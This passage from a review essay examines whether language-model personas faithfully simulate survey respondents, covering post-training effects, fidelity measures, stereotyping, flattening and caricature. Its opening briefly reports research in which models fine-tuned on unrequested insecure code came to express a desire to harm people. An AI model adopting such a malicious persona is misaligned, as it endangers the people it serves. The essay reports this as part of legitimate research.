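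Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, think that much of the distinction still holds. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that a language model learns to portray many characters during its first training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code. These models also began to express a desire to harm people, but only if the users in the training examples hadn't asked for insecure code. The code was the same in both cases, but writing it suggests a malicious character only when nobody asked for it.

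They are unsure how complete this account is. On what they call the operating system view, the language model is neutral machinery and all the goals belong to characters. On the shoggoth view, named after an alien creature, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the intermediate router view, a simple mechanism selects which character appears. The router view matters for surveys because a mechanism that had learned to please users might select a renter they find convincing over one who resembles real renters.

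An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, counts against the strictest version of the simulator view. Marks and colleagues gave the model an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a probability exercise and a plan to poison a city's water, and had it continue the message. 88 percent of the time, the model wrote that the coin had chosen the exercise, and 1 percent of the time that it had chosen the poisoning. In similar tests, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently influenced text written in the user's voice. The researchers consider "persona leakage" as one possible explanation, meaning that the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, so that a simulated landlord, for example, might be kinder to his tenants than real landlords are.

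Marks and colleagues' theory is also hard to refute. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 once said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and immediately took it back. Marks and colleagues suggest that the language model was trying to portray a coherent character and failed. This may be so, but if unhumanlike behaviour can be explained as a failed portrayal, very little behaviour could count against the theory.

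If post-training does select an Assistant, a persona prompt could either replace the Assistant with the group member or have the Assistant play that member. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the second possibility "second-order simulation".

### Speaking as a group member and describing the group

The two possibilities suggest different results. If the prompt replaces the Assistant, the answers to a repeated question should vary about as much as the answers of real people who fit the description. If the Assistant is instead playing, say, a Democrat, it may give what it takes to be the typical Democrat's answer every time, but still accurately report, when asked, how Democrats are divided.

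Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In what they call emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in free text, as a survey participant, and another language model matched the answers to the survey's four options. In estimation, the models stated the percentages directly. The researchers did this for the general public and six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes.

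| | Qwen3-14B | Olmo-3 7B | Olmo-3 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emulation error, base | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Emulation error, post-trained | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Estimation error, base | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Estimation error, post-trained | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Differences between groups in emulation, base (real = 1) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Differences between groups in emulation, post-trained (real = 1) | 2.24 | 2.01 | 2.06 |

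The errors are total variation distances. The post-trained models were much worse at speaking as participants, and two of the three were better at describing the groups. Their free-text answers were also repetitive, with 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word sequences as the base models' answers. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error of all, 0.14.

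The base models were only modestly successful at emulation. Their error was about the same as the 0.27 you would get by guessing that all four options are equally popular. But they did clearly better than this guess on the Wasserstein distance, so their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones.

The figures for group differences are less informative than they look. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another favour a rent cap, a distance of 0.20. A model that always gives each group's most common answer would produce a distance of 1. If the true figures were 60 and 55 percent, the same model would show no difference. So post-trained models could exaggerate some group differences and erase others merely by repeating the most common answer. The base models' figure of about 0.7 could also arise simply because they ignored the group label in three answers out of ten.

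Another problem with the comparison is that the prompts differed. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had already said, for instance, that they were a Democrat. The post-trained models were instructed to generate the response that a person with a given attribute would give. A model that then gives the most typical answer has arguably followed the instruction.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, provide evidence that post-training matters even when the prompt stays the same. They took the difference between the weights of the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, added varying amounts of it to the base model, and asked each model to choose among options with stated probabilities. The average error rose from 0.20 for the base model to 0.46 when they added the full difference. More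 training on computer code, without instructions, did not cause a similar increase.

They also ran a survey test with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it 100 Pew questions, each under 100 personas, and the pooled answers differed from the real distribution by 0.46 on average. When they asked the model directly how the public would answer, the error was 0.22. They then repeated 100 pairings of a persona and a question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the answer was the same every time.

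A real person who opposes a rent cap on Monday will usually oppose it on Tuesday, so repeating an answer isn't a fault in itself. But each of these personas consisted of six facts, such as age, income and party, and many people who share all six disagree with each other. On the simulator view, a fresh call should often produce a different person who fits the description, but GPT-4o mostly produced the same one.

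Post-training may simply concentrate probability on one answer, whatever the task. This is the simplest explanation of these results, and it doesn't involve an Assistant. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, without any persona, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge this alternative to second-order simulation, and their experiment can't rule it out. The effect varies between newer models. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11 percent of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time.

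### What the gap implies for reasons and stereotypes

A model whose persona always gives a group's typical answer may still be able to describe accurately how the group divides. The model then has more information about the group than the persona reveals, so the stereotype may be in the performance rather than in the model's knowledge, as when an actor who knows many priests still plays the stock one. Poor emulation is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents the reasons behind people's answers. So is accurate estimation, since a pollster can forecast answers without knowing why people give them.

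If GPT-4o's personas and its descriptions drew on one model of reasons, we might expect both to do well on the same questions. Jang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the personas' errors and the descriptions' errors (0.008). This counts somewhat against the reasons explanation but isn't decisive, because the personas tended to repeat one answer, which could hide a common source.

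Better emulation wouldn't settle the matter either. Jang and colleagues reduced the personas' average error from 0.46 to 0.36 by varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones. So the model had useful information about the parties that the standard prompt didn't bring out. But the changes that raised the personas' fidelity gave them no new reasons to act on, since the position of "strongly agree" in a list isn't a reason to change one's mind about immigration.

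It would be more informative to ask a simulated renter twenty questions in one conversation, then repeat this in new conversations with the same description. If the model represents renters' reasons and can answer based on them, it should produce a different renter in many of the conversations, each with consistent views. If it relies on a stereotype, it should keep producing the same renter, or one whose views vary with no connection between them.

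## Measuring the match and working out what a good score supports

The hope that one language model could stand in for many different groups dates from 2022, when Argyle, Busby and colleagues published *Out of One, Many*. Starting from the familiar complaint that language models absorb the prejudices in their training text, they argued that a model contains many biases rather than one, and that describing a person in the prompt selects among them. They defined algorithmic fidelity as how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups.

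Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging how well a model's answers match those of people. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content. They should also show the same patterns among ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds because suitable measures differ between fields.

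"Out of One, Many" tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, with personas copied from real American respondents. In one study, each persona listed four words that describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. But the task strongly encourages stereotypes. For example, one strong Republican persona described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist.

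Another study compared each persona's vote for president with the matching respondent's. The correlations were 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training data ended. But the personas included party and ideology. For strong partisans the correlation was at least 0.99, while for independents who leaned to neither party it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in the three elections. A model relying on party labels would produce this pattern, although such independents are also hard for anyone to predict.

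In the most demanding study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then measured how strongly each pair of items was associated in the simulated and human data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference between the two was only 0.026, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in such an average.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, were less encouraging. They compared nine models with the US public and 60 groups within it on 1,498 Pew questions. Their score for a question with N ordered options is

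1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

so that 1 is a perfect match. On the question about paying bills, the real answers of high earners and the public are 0.41 apart, which gives 1 − 0.41/2 = 0.80. A score of 0.8 therefore sounds better than it is. Without a persona, every model was further from the public than any of the 60 groups was.

Santurkar and colleagues then prompted the models to answer as members of 22 groups. Most models improved modestly but still simulated some groups better than others, even though the researchers used whichever of three prompts worked best for each question. Text-davinci-003 typically put over 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, and it gave answers approving of Joe Biden a probability above 99 percent. Anyone who checked only the most common answer would have called it highly representative of Democrats.

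### Group-level matching in 2026

In several tests from 2026, richer persona descriptions didn't improve the match. They usually should if a persona prompt works by giving the model a person to reason about.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave language models personas built from up to eight facts about each US respondent to the World Values Survey. Llama-2-13B gave the respondent's own answer 36.6 percent of the time with these personas and 37.0 percent without them. Qwen3-4B did so 39.8 percent of the time with personas and 39.1 percent without. Random guessing would have scored 27.3 percent. These results are weak evidence about how well models match the answers of groups, because both models are small and the test scored individual answers.

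*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) scored whole groups with a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). The model wrote personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers, and the paper compared these with much shorter prompts. The table gives some of the average total variation distances for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and two Pew surveys.

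| What the prompt contained | General Social Survey | Pew, wave 26 | Pew, wave 29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.171 |
| Country | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.139 |
| One group label, such as "male" | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.130 |
| Personas the model invented for the group | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.157 |
| Personas from film reviews | 0.169 | 0.197 | 0.176 |
| Personas from shopping histories | 0.163 | 0.189 | 0.160 |

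A short label was hard to beat, partly because the model often guessed the reviewers' and shoppers' demographics wrongly and so put their personas in the wrong groups. But on data from one social science experiment, the label did worse than the bare question (0.323 for the label, 0.311 for the bare question).

Country names have a similar effect. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used two small models to simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the personas contained only age and gender, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 for the main model. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone gave the same result. A full profile of 20 facts gave 0.44. Wang concludes that the name triggers an assumption about the country that details about the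 respondent don't change.

Newer models still have some of the old problems. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 simulate 2,012 Singaporeans on immigration and ethics. The average answers were moderately accurate, but the simulated opinions varied too little and were related to each other in the wrong ways.

Group-level simulation looks most impressive for elections. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 the profiles of 3,880 Czechs, including age, education, region and income but not political views. For each profile, the model estimated the chance of voting and the chance of choosing each party. The researchers multiplied the two and added up the results. The best simulations missed the parties' shares in the 2021 election by about 2.5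 percentage points on average, an error comparable to that of good pre-election polls.

### Why a perfect match can have more than one cause

Suppose 60 of 100 renters support a rent cap. Thirty support it only because they couldn't afford a rent increase, and the other thirty only because they think landlords' profits are unfair. If the city then introduces a subsidy that covers any increase, and nothing else changes, support falls to 30.

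Three simulations could give this result. The first is a lookup table that stores "renters, rent cap, 60 percent". The second has a model of reasons that includes both groups of supporters. The third has a wrong model of reasons, in which all 60 supporters are afraid of an increase.

| | Support before the subsidy | Support after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real renters | 60% | 30% |
| Lookup table | 60% | 60% |
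| Correct model of reasons | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong model of reasons | 60% | 0% |

Before the subsidy, all three have a total variation distance of zero from the real renters. Their answers are identical, so no better measure could separate them. After the subsidy, the lookup table and the wrong model of reasons are both 0.30 away from the real renters, in opposite directions. So even if we knew that a language model was using reasons, a perfect match would not show that it was using the renters' reasons.

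### How far a match should change one's mind

A match can still be evidence for one explanation over another. How strong it is depends on how likely the match was under each:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(match given reasons) / P(match given stereotype)

For simplicity, suppose a model has either the right reasons for a group's answers or only a stereotype of the group, and that the two are equally likely. On a familiar question, a model with the right reasons might match the group 90 percent of the time, and a model with only a stereotype 80 percent. A match then puts the odds in favor of the right reasons at 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises their probability from 50 to just 53 percent. On a harder question, the figures might be 70 and 20 percent, so a match would put the odds at 3.5 and raise the probability to 78 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a harder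 test can be more informative even though good models fail it more often.

Ten easy questions could in principle provide as much evidence as one hard one, since matching on all ten would give odds of about 3.2 to 1 (1.125^10), or 76 percent. This requires the ten results to be independent, which they rarely are. If all ten questions divide people by party, ten matches provide little more evidence than one.

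We can't observe the 80 percent directly, but researchers can estimate it roughly by giving the same test to a method that plainly has no reasons in it. Wang did this by predicting each country's average answer from the averages of its neighbours. The typical correlation was 0.55, at least as high as for any of the personas described above. The predictions were also much closer to the actual level of opinion, with a typical error of 5.6 percent of the scale, compared with 18.0 percent for the full personas. So ranking European countries about as well as these models did is very little evidence that a language model has a model of reasons.

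Hullman and colleagues cite a case in which the ratio may be close to one. In a 2025 study of 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people, and also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. The figures vary by model, but at rates like these a researcher could learn almost nothing from a simulated effect about whether the real one exists.

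*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) provides a better test, because the stereotype that old people are lonelier gives the wrong answer. It compares three current models with surveys in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In all four countries, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than people over 65. Only one model got this order right everywhere, and another reversed it in Italy and Poland. Two of the three overestimated older people's loneliness in every country, by about 0.6 to 2.0 points on a scale from 3 to 9, but were within about half a point for the young. Relying on the stereotype would cause roughly this error. The model that got the order right everywhere deserves some credit, though it may simply have learned from published research that young people are lonely.

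### The case for broad, structured matching

A defender of persona fidelity could object that all this treats survey questions one at a time. Suppose half of a town supports a rent cap, the other half supports a tax cut for landlords, and nobody supports both. A simulation that assigns each opinion independently to a random half of its residents gets both totals right. But a quarter of its residents support both policies and a quarter support neither, so its total variation distance from the town over the four combinations is 0.50. Matching the combinations of many answers is much harder than matching each answer separately, and a model that does so has presumably captured something about how opinions fit together.

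Accurate answers across a wide range of profiles would also have to come from something more compact than a lookup table. Ten facts with five possible values each give 5^10 possible profiles, or almost ten million. A table covering 100 questions for each profile would need about a billion entries, and a survey of 3,880 people would leave nearly all of them empty. The same argument applies to Block's table of conversations.

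For example, in the Czech simulation, Neruda and colleagues calculated how the parties' simulated shares correlated across profiles. SPOLU and the alliance of the Pirates and Mayors, both opposition coalitions, were strongly correlated (0.76), while the alliance and the governing party ANO were negatively correlated (−0.81). A separate panel of real voters showed about 370,000 people moving from the alliance to SPOLU late in the campaign, and virtually none moving between the alliance and ANO.

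Success on unseen questions strengthens the case. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, its predictions were 26 percent closer to human response distributions than the original model's. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from respondents' demographics and their answers to 80 percent of the General Social Survey. The gain on the remaining questions was smaller, but these personas scored better than the single group label in all three random splits (0.111 against 0.131, 0.139 against 0.147, and 0.153 against 0.169, where lower is better).

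Changing one fact in a persona can also move the answers in the right direction. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), changing only the respondent's country shifted the average answers in the same direction as the real difference between the countries 72 percent of the time. The correlation between simulated and real differences was 0.655.

These results make a pure lookup table very unlikely. They are weaker evidence against stereotypes, because a stereotype can be compact too. A formula that adds up one weight for each value of each fact needs only 50 weights per question to cover all ten million people. It could record that older people lean one way and graduates the other without representing why. A single left-right scale would also produce correlations among dozens of political opinions. Even the Czech coalitions could come from a rough idea of what sort of person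 votes for each party.

Simulated answers also often get the relationships between questions wrong. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) scored how closely simulated correlations between World Values Survey questions followed the human pattern in ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other, while a small model given persona prompts scored 0.158. Others had trained a version of the same model on posts from Reddit communities. It matched single questions better but scored only 0.090 on the correlations. A model can therefore do better on separate questions while doing worse at reproducing how opinions relate to each other. The distorted relationships in GPT-5.4's Singaporean personas suggest that the problem isn't confined to small models.

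Structured matching is still the best evidence that surveys alone can provide. It would be more convincing if it held up on topics where opinions don't follow party lines, and if an additive formula or a left–right scale failed the same test.

### What a validation has to rule out

Memorised results remain a concern, especially with elections. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result of the 2021 Czech election, its error was only 0.5 points, about a fifth of the best simulations' error. This gap suggests the simulations weren't simply copying the result. But the training data would also have included a lot of commentary on how Czechs of different ages and education levels voted, which is what the simulations needed. The researchers call elections an unusually favourable case and suggest testing less publicised subjects, such as personality traits or trust in institutions.

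The wording of the answer options can matter as much as the persona. The European Social Survey asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and on its scale a higher number means less agreement. When Wang gave the models the numbers without saying what they meant, the main model ranked the countries nearly in reverse order (−0.82). On questions scored in this direction, adding the country's name usually made the ranking worse. When Wang described the two ends of the scale in words, adding the name improved the ranking on 8 of 10 such questions. A bad score can therefore be as misleading as a good one, since the model had useful information about the countries even when it ranked them badly.

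This sensitivity gives researchers many chances to find a match. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of their choices: the model, its temperature or reasoning setting, how much demographic detail to include, and how to present the scale. Suppose someone tries the harder test above in five formats and reports the best result. If the attempts are independent, a model with only a stereotype now passes with probability 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67, and one with reasons passes almost every time. A match then raises an even prior that the model has reasons to about 60 percent, instead of 78. Choosing the format in advance, or on a separate set of questions, avoids this inflated pass rate.

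Hullman and colleagues set out the conditions for relying on simulated answers where no human data exist. The model must not have been trained on the questions, or its accuracy on the tested ones will overstate its accuracy on the rest. Researchers can rarely check this for the most accurate models because their developers don't publish the training data. They can use questions written after the training data ended, but only one of the 53 studies in a review had compared models' predictions on new scenarios with people's predictions. Alternatively, they can define a complete set of questions, draw a random sample, and use one part of the sample to choose the prompt and the other to score the model. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy for that set even if the model has memorised some of the answers, but the memorised answers still aren't evidence that the model has reasons for them.

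Small errors also have to be unrelated to what the researcher is studying. Say 60 percent of renters and 40 percent of homeowners support a rent cap, and a simulation puts the figures at 64 and 36. The simulation is within four points for each group and, if the groups are equally large, exactly right for the two combined. But it puts the gap between them at 28 points instead of 20, which would badly mislead anyone using it to learn how far renting shapes opinion.

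Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which uses a smaller sample of human answers to correct estimates from simulated ones. A researcher might interview 200 renters, simulate the same 200, and find that the simulation overstates support for a policy by eight points. She can then subtract eight points from the estimate for 10,000 other simulated renters. If the human sample is properly drawn, the correction works whatever caused the error. A simulation based on a crude stereotype of renters could therefore contribute to an accurate estimate of their opinions, as long as the sample included enough real renters to correct it.

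## Testing whether the answers sound like members or like outsiders

A persona might choose the same survey options as real renters and still talk about renting the way a homeowner would. To check for this, researchers collect two sets of human texts: in-group portrayals, which are what members of a group say when they speak for themselves, and out-group imitations, which are what non-members say when asked to speak as members. For example, renters might describe what renting is like, and homeowners might describe it as if they rented. If the persona's answers are closer to the homeowners' imitations than to the renters' own accounts, that is some evidence that the model retrieved an outsider's stereotype.

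Kambhatla and colleagues ran the human half of this design in 2022, asking White and Black Americans to describe themselves both as members of their own race and as members of a race they imagined belonging to. *Marked Personas* (2023) gave language models the same prompt and compared the models' descriptions with the human ones.

### Sixteen groups and their imitators

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) applied the test to 16 identities. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, 100 members and 100 outsiders for each identity. The identities covered race, gender, age and disability, plus four combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. Then 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models answered each question 100 times per persona.

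One of the nine questions asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two were about political topics on which survey data suggested the identity matters most, such as immigration and climate change for the disability groups. Three were annotation tasks, in which racial groups judged whether messages were offensive and gender groups rewrote complaints in a positive light. The last three were brainstorming questions, for which the researchers compared the models' answers only with each other.

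People and models answered in their own words, so the researchers used six measures of how similar the answers were. Two compared the words and two-word sequences in the answers, and two compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. In each pair, one measured the average distance to all the answers from a human group, and the other measured the distance to the closest answer. The last two rated each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how hard it made the group's life sound, then compared the ratings. The researchers first removed words like "woman" that named the identity outright.

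Four models and six measures give 24 comparisons per question. The table shows how often the models were significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Persona | What life is like (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models' answers were also closer to those of outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and in 26 for women. This effect did not appear in the annotation tasks, where neither personas nor people differed much by identity.

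One of GPT-4's answers about immigration shows what the numbers might reflect. Answering as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person trying to sound blind might well write this, but someone with impaired vision has little reason to bring up their eyesight when asked about border policy.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans rarely mention their own race because they tend to see it as the norm, while other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

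### How much the resemblance shows

The score of 23 out of 24 is less conclusive than it sounds because the 24 comparisons all reuse the same 200 human answers, so they are far from independent. The members' answers also often didn't differ significantly from the outsiders' imitations. If renters and homeowners write nearly the same thing, it doesn't matter much which of them a persona is closer to. The clearest differences between members and outsiders were for Black people and Black women, who aren't among the groups in the table.

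Chatbots probably wrote some of the answers collected from people. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers about life in the group and judged that chatbots had written 8 of the 100 imitations of women but none of the women's own answers. For non-binary people, it was 6 imitations and 2 members' answers. The researchers found no reliable way to filter these out, so they left them in. This is a particular problem for the measures that use the closest human answer, because a few chatbot-written imitations could be the closest match for many GPT answers. Such imitations can't explain the whole pattern, since for men and Millennials the suspicious answers were more common among members. But nobody checked the answers about White people or people with impaired vision in this way.

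A model might also resemble outsiders only because both write vaguely. A homeowner imitating a renter has no particular landlord or broken boiler to complain about, so the imitation will tend to be vague, and language models often write vaguely too. A persona could therefore resemble the homeowners in style without reflecting any of their mistaken beliefs about renters. Researchers could distinguish vague style from mistaken beliefs by asking some of the renters to describe renting without personal details.

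Human judges might notice things that these measures miss, but it matters who the judges are. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), judges chose between a real person's answers and simulations of that person. Five strangers chose some of the simulations more often than the real answers, while seven acquaintances chose the real answers most often. The samples are tiny, but the result makes sense, because strangers can only judge whether an answer sounds human. The same was true of the judges who could barely tell GPT-3's word lists from human ones in 2022. Participants in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) found a persona's statements largely accurate, but one objected that "everything is just so pleasant and nobody would say this".

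### Flattening, and attempts to undo it

Simulated answers also tend to lose the differences among a group's members, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. They found it in all four models, for nearly every group and on nearly every measure of variety. When they converted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers into ratings from 1 to 5, a hundred answers typically covered only three of the five ratings. In answers about non-binary life, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. The human answers varied more, and one participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

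Raising the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, made GPT-4's answers as varied in wording as the human ones only at a setting of 1.4, when it began to produce nonsense words. Even then, the answers fell short on the measures of meaning and on the ratings. This is roughly what we should expect, because a model has to choose many words that all fit the same opinion to produce, for example, a renter who opposes rent caps. A higher temperature makes each word more random separately, so it mostly disrupts the wording.

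Replacing the label with a name did more to reduce the resemblance to outsiders. For instance, the researchers told the models to speak exactly like Darnell Pierre instead of asking for a Black man. They tried two names for each of four groups. The names often moved the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members had written, though not for Black men on one of the small open models, and they helped less for White people. The researchers reasoned that online text often comes with its author's name but rarely states the author's race.

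Some researchers use identity prompts only to get a wider range of ideas, for example when testing a product. For this purpose, Wang and colleagues compared demographic labels with personality types, political leanings, star signs and random personas, such as someone with a cat named George. On every model, at least one of the alternatives produced a range at least as wide as demographic labels did. Star signs did well on one model, but random personas usually produced the widest range, partly because the answers repeated details of the persona.

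The researchers object that demographic labels essentialise identity, treating it as a fixed nature that determines what someone will say. They also object on ethical grounds to speaking for others. When told to answer as a Black woman, GPT-4 opened answers with "Hey girl!", and as a White man, with "Hey buddy". If a star sign produces as much variety, that is a good reason to leave race out of a brainstorming prompt. But a researcher who wants to know what Black women think can't use a persona with random traits in their place.

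### Caricature

A year earlier, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a way to measure stereotyping in personas without collecting human answers. They define a caricature as a depiction that exaggerates its subject's distinguishing features.

Their method needs three sets of texts from the same model. In one set, an unspecified person comments on a topic, such as computers. In another, the persona writes with no topic given, and in the third, the persona comments on the topic. A simple classifier first tries to distinguish the persona's comments from the unspecified person's. If it can't, there is no caricature. Otherwise, the researchers find the words that are typical of the persona and those typical of the topic, and use their embeddings to define a scale that runs from topic to persona. The exaggeration score is

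(s − t) / (p − t)

where s is the average position of the persona's comments on the topic, t that of the unspecified person's comments, and p that of the persona's texts without a topic. A score of 0 means that the persona discusses computers like anyone else. A score of 1 means that it writes as though nobody had mentioned computers.

When GPT-4 wrote comments for an online forum, the scores were highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. The simulated non-binary person, asked to post about computers and electronics, wrote mainly about identity. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, perhaps because a broad topic leaves the model little to write about except the persona.

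The score detects one way a model can fail to try on a perspective. In Camp's terms, a persona should notice different things about a tram line, while a caricature hardly notices the tram line. However, the score has no human benchmark. Some non-binary people probably do mention their identity when they write about computers, and the method doesn't establish how often a faithful persona should do so. A low score doesn't prove quality either. GPT-4's simulated women scored low, yet they wrote things like an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner. The review stayed on topic, but the choice of product was a stereotype.

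### Whether newer models can escape

Wang and colleagues argue that newer models can't easily overcome these limitations if developers keep training them the same way. They give separate arguments for answers that sound like outsiders and for flattening.

Online text rarely states who wrote it. When a text does mention an identity, an outsider is at least as likely to have written it as a member. Suppose homeowners wrote 70 percent of the passages in which a renter speaks, for example in novels, and renters wrote the other 30 percent. A model that reproduced these passages perfectly would give a 70:30 mixture of the two views. If the total variation distance between the two views is d, the mixture is 0.7d from the renters' view and 0.3d from the homeowners' view. More training on the same text wouldn't bring the model closer to the renters' view, because its answers already match the text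 exactly.

A related problem arises even without imitation. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) describes a study of risky decisions in which language models' choices were closer to what people expected others to choose than to what people actually chose. People tend to assume that others are more rational than themselves, and the models may have learned this assumption.

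The argument seems sound, but it is mainly about the prompt. The renters' 30 percent is still in the model. A prompt with details that renters mention often and homeowners rarely would make the renters' passages more relevant and should shift the mixture toward them. So a newer model could avoid the problem with a better prompt and still have it with a bare label.

The argument about flattening is weaker. It says that training for likelihood rewards a model for the most common answer and so discourages variety. But the usual training loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If 70 percent of renters say yes to a question and 30 percent say no, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 has a loss of

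−0.7 ln(0.70) − 0.3 ln(0.30) = 0.61

whereas a model that gives it 0.95 has a loss of

−0.7 ln(0.95) − 0.3 ln(0.05) = 0.93

The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the real shares, so this kind of training penalises flattening. Comparisons of base and post-trained models by Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training is a more likely cause. None of the four models in the 2023 experiments was a base model. One had been fine-tuned without the moralising examples and still gave flat answers, but it was still an instruction-following model. Wang and colleagues make no claim about training that departs from maximising the likelihood of online text, for example by linking texts to their authors' identities.

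Several studies have since tested parts of this on newer models. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups. The non-binary personas were the least varied. Some words kept recurring, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for all the non-White groups. Although the prompts were in English, up to 10.5 percent of the Hispanic personas' texts were not, compared with at most 0.8 percent for the other groups. The larger models were no better. Llama-3.3-70B was among the worst, and OLMo-2-7B, with a tenth of the parameters, did best.

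Every model used fewer of these recurring words when the prompt gave a surname such as "Ms. Garcia", or used an interview in which the persona had already stated their race and gender. The interview format also slightly reduced the best model's average distance from real survey answers, from about 0.14 to 0.12. But Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so they couldn't say how often real Hispanic women mention their heritage.

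Giving a model real conversation may work better than giving it a label. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) tested how strongly seven models homogenised people from the same culture, on a measure where the human baseline is 50 percent. The average was 66.2 percent when the models received an explicit profile and 43.8 percent when they received real dialogue. All seven models improved with dialogue, but they needed different amounts of it. DeepSeek-V3 improved from the first turn, while GPT-5.1 improved only with the full dialogue. This fits the idea that the label causes much of the homogenisation.

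However, a label doesn't always produce a stereotype. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models rated a Dutch youth dialect against standard Dutch. Most showed strong stereotypical associations, especially with social class. But one model's ratings seem to have contradicted the stereotype when it was told to answer as a member of the group, and to have been neutral otherwise.

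Other studies find that the old faults persist. *Unequal Voices* (2025) reports that a significant share of texts about queer personas contained explicit signs of their identity even in neutral social settings. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared 1,080 posts by simulated disabled people with 1,250 Reddit posts by real ones. Depending on the model, 96 to 99.7 percent of the simulated posts were positive in tone, while 53 percent of the real posts were negative. GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no signs of depression even when the persona had depression. Words typical of the models' posts included "grateful" and "journey", while those typical of real users' posts included "job" and "pain".

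The gap is large, but its cause is unclear. People may go to a support forum because they are having a bad day, whereas the prompts asked the personas to introduce themselves. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, may also make every persona sound cheerful. Bombieri and colleagues didn't ask non-disabled people to imitate disabled ones, so we don't know whether outsiders would have written the same inspiring posts.

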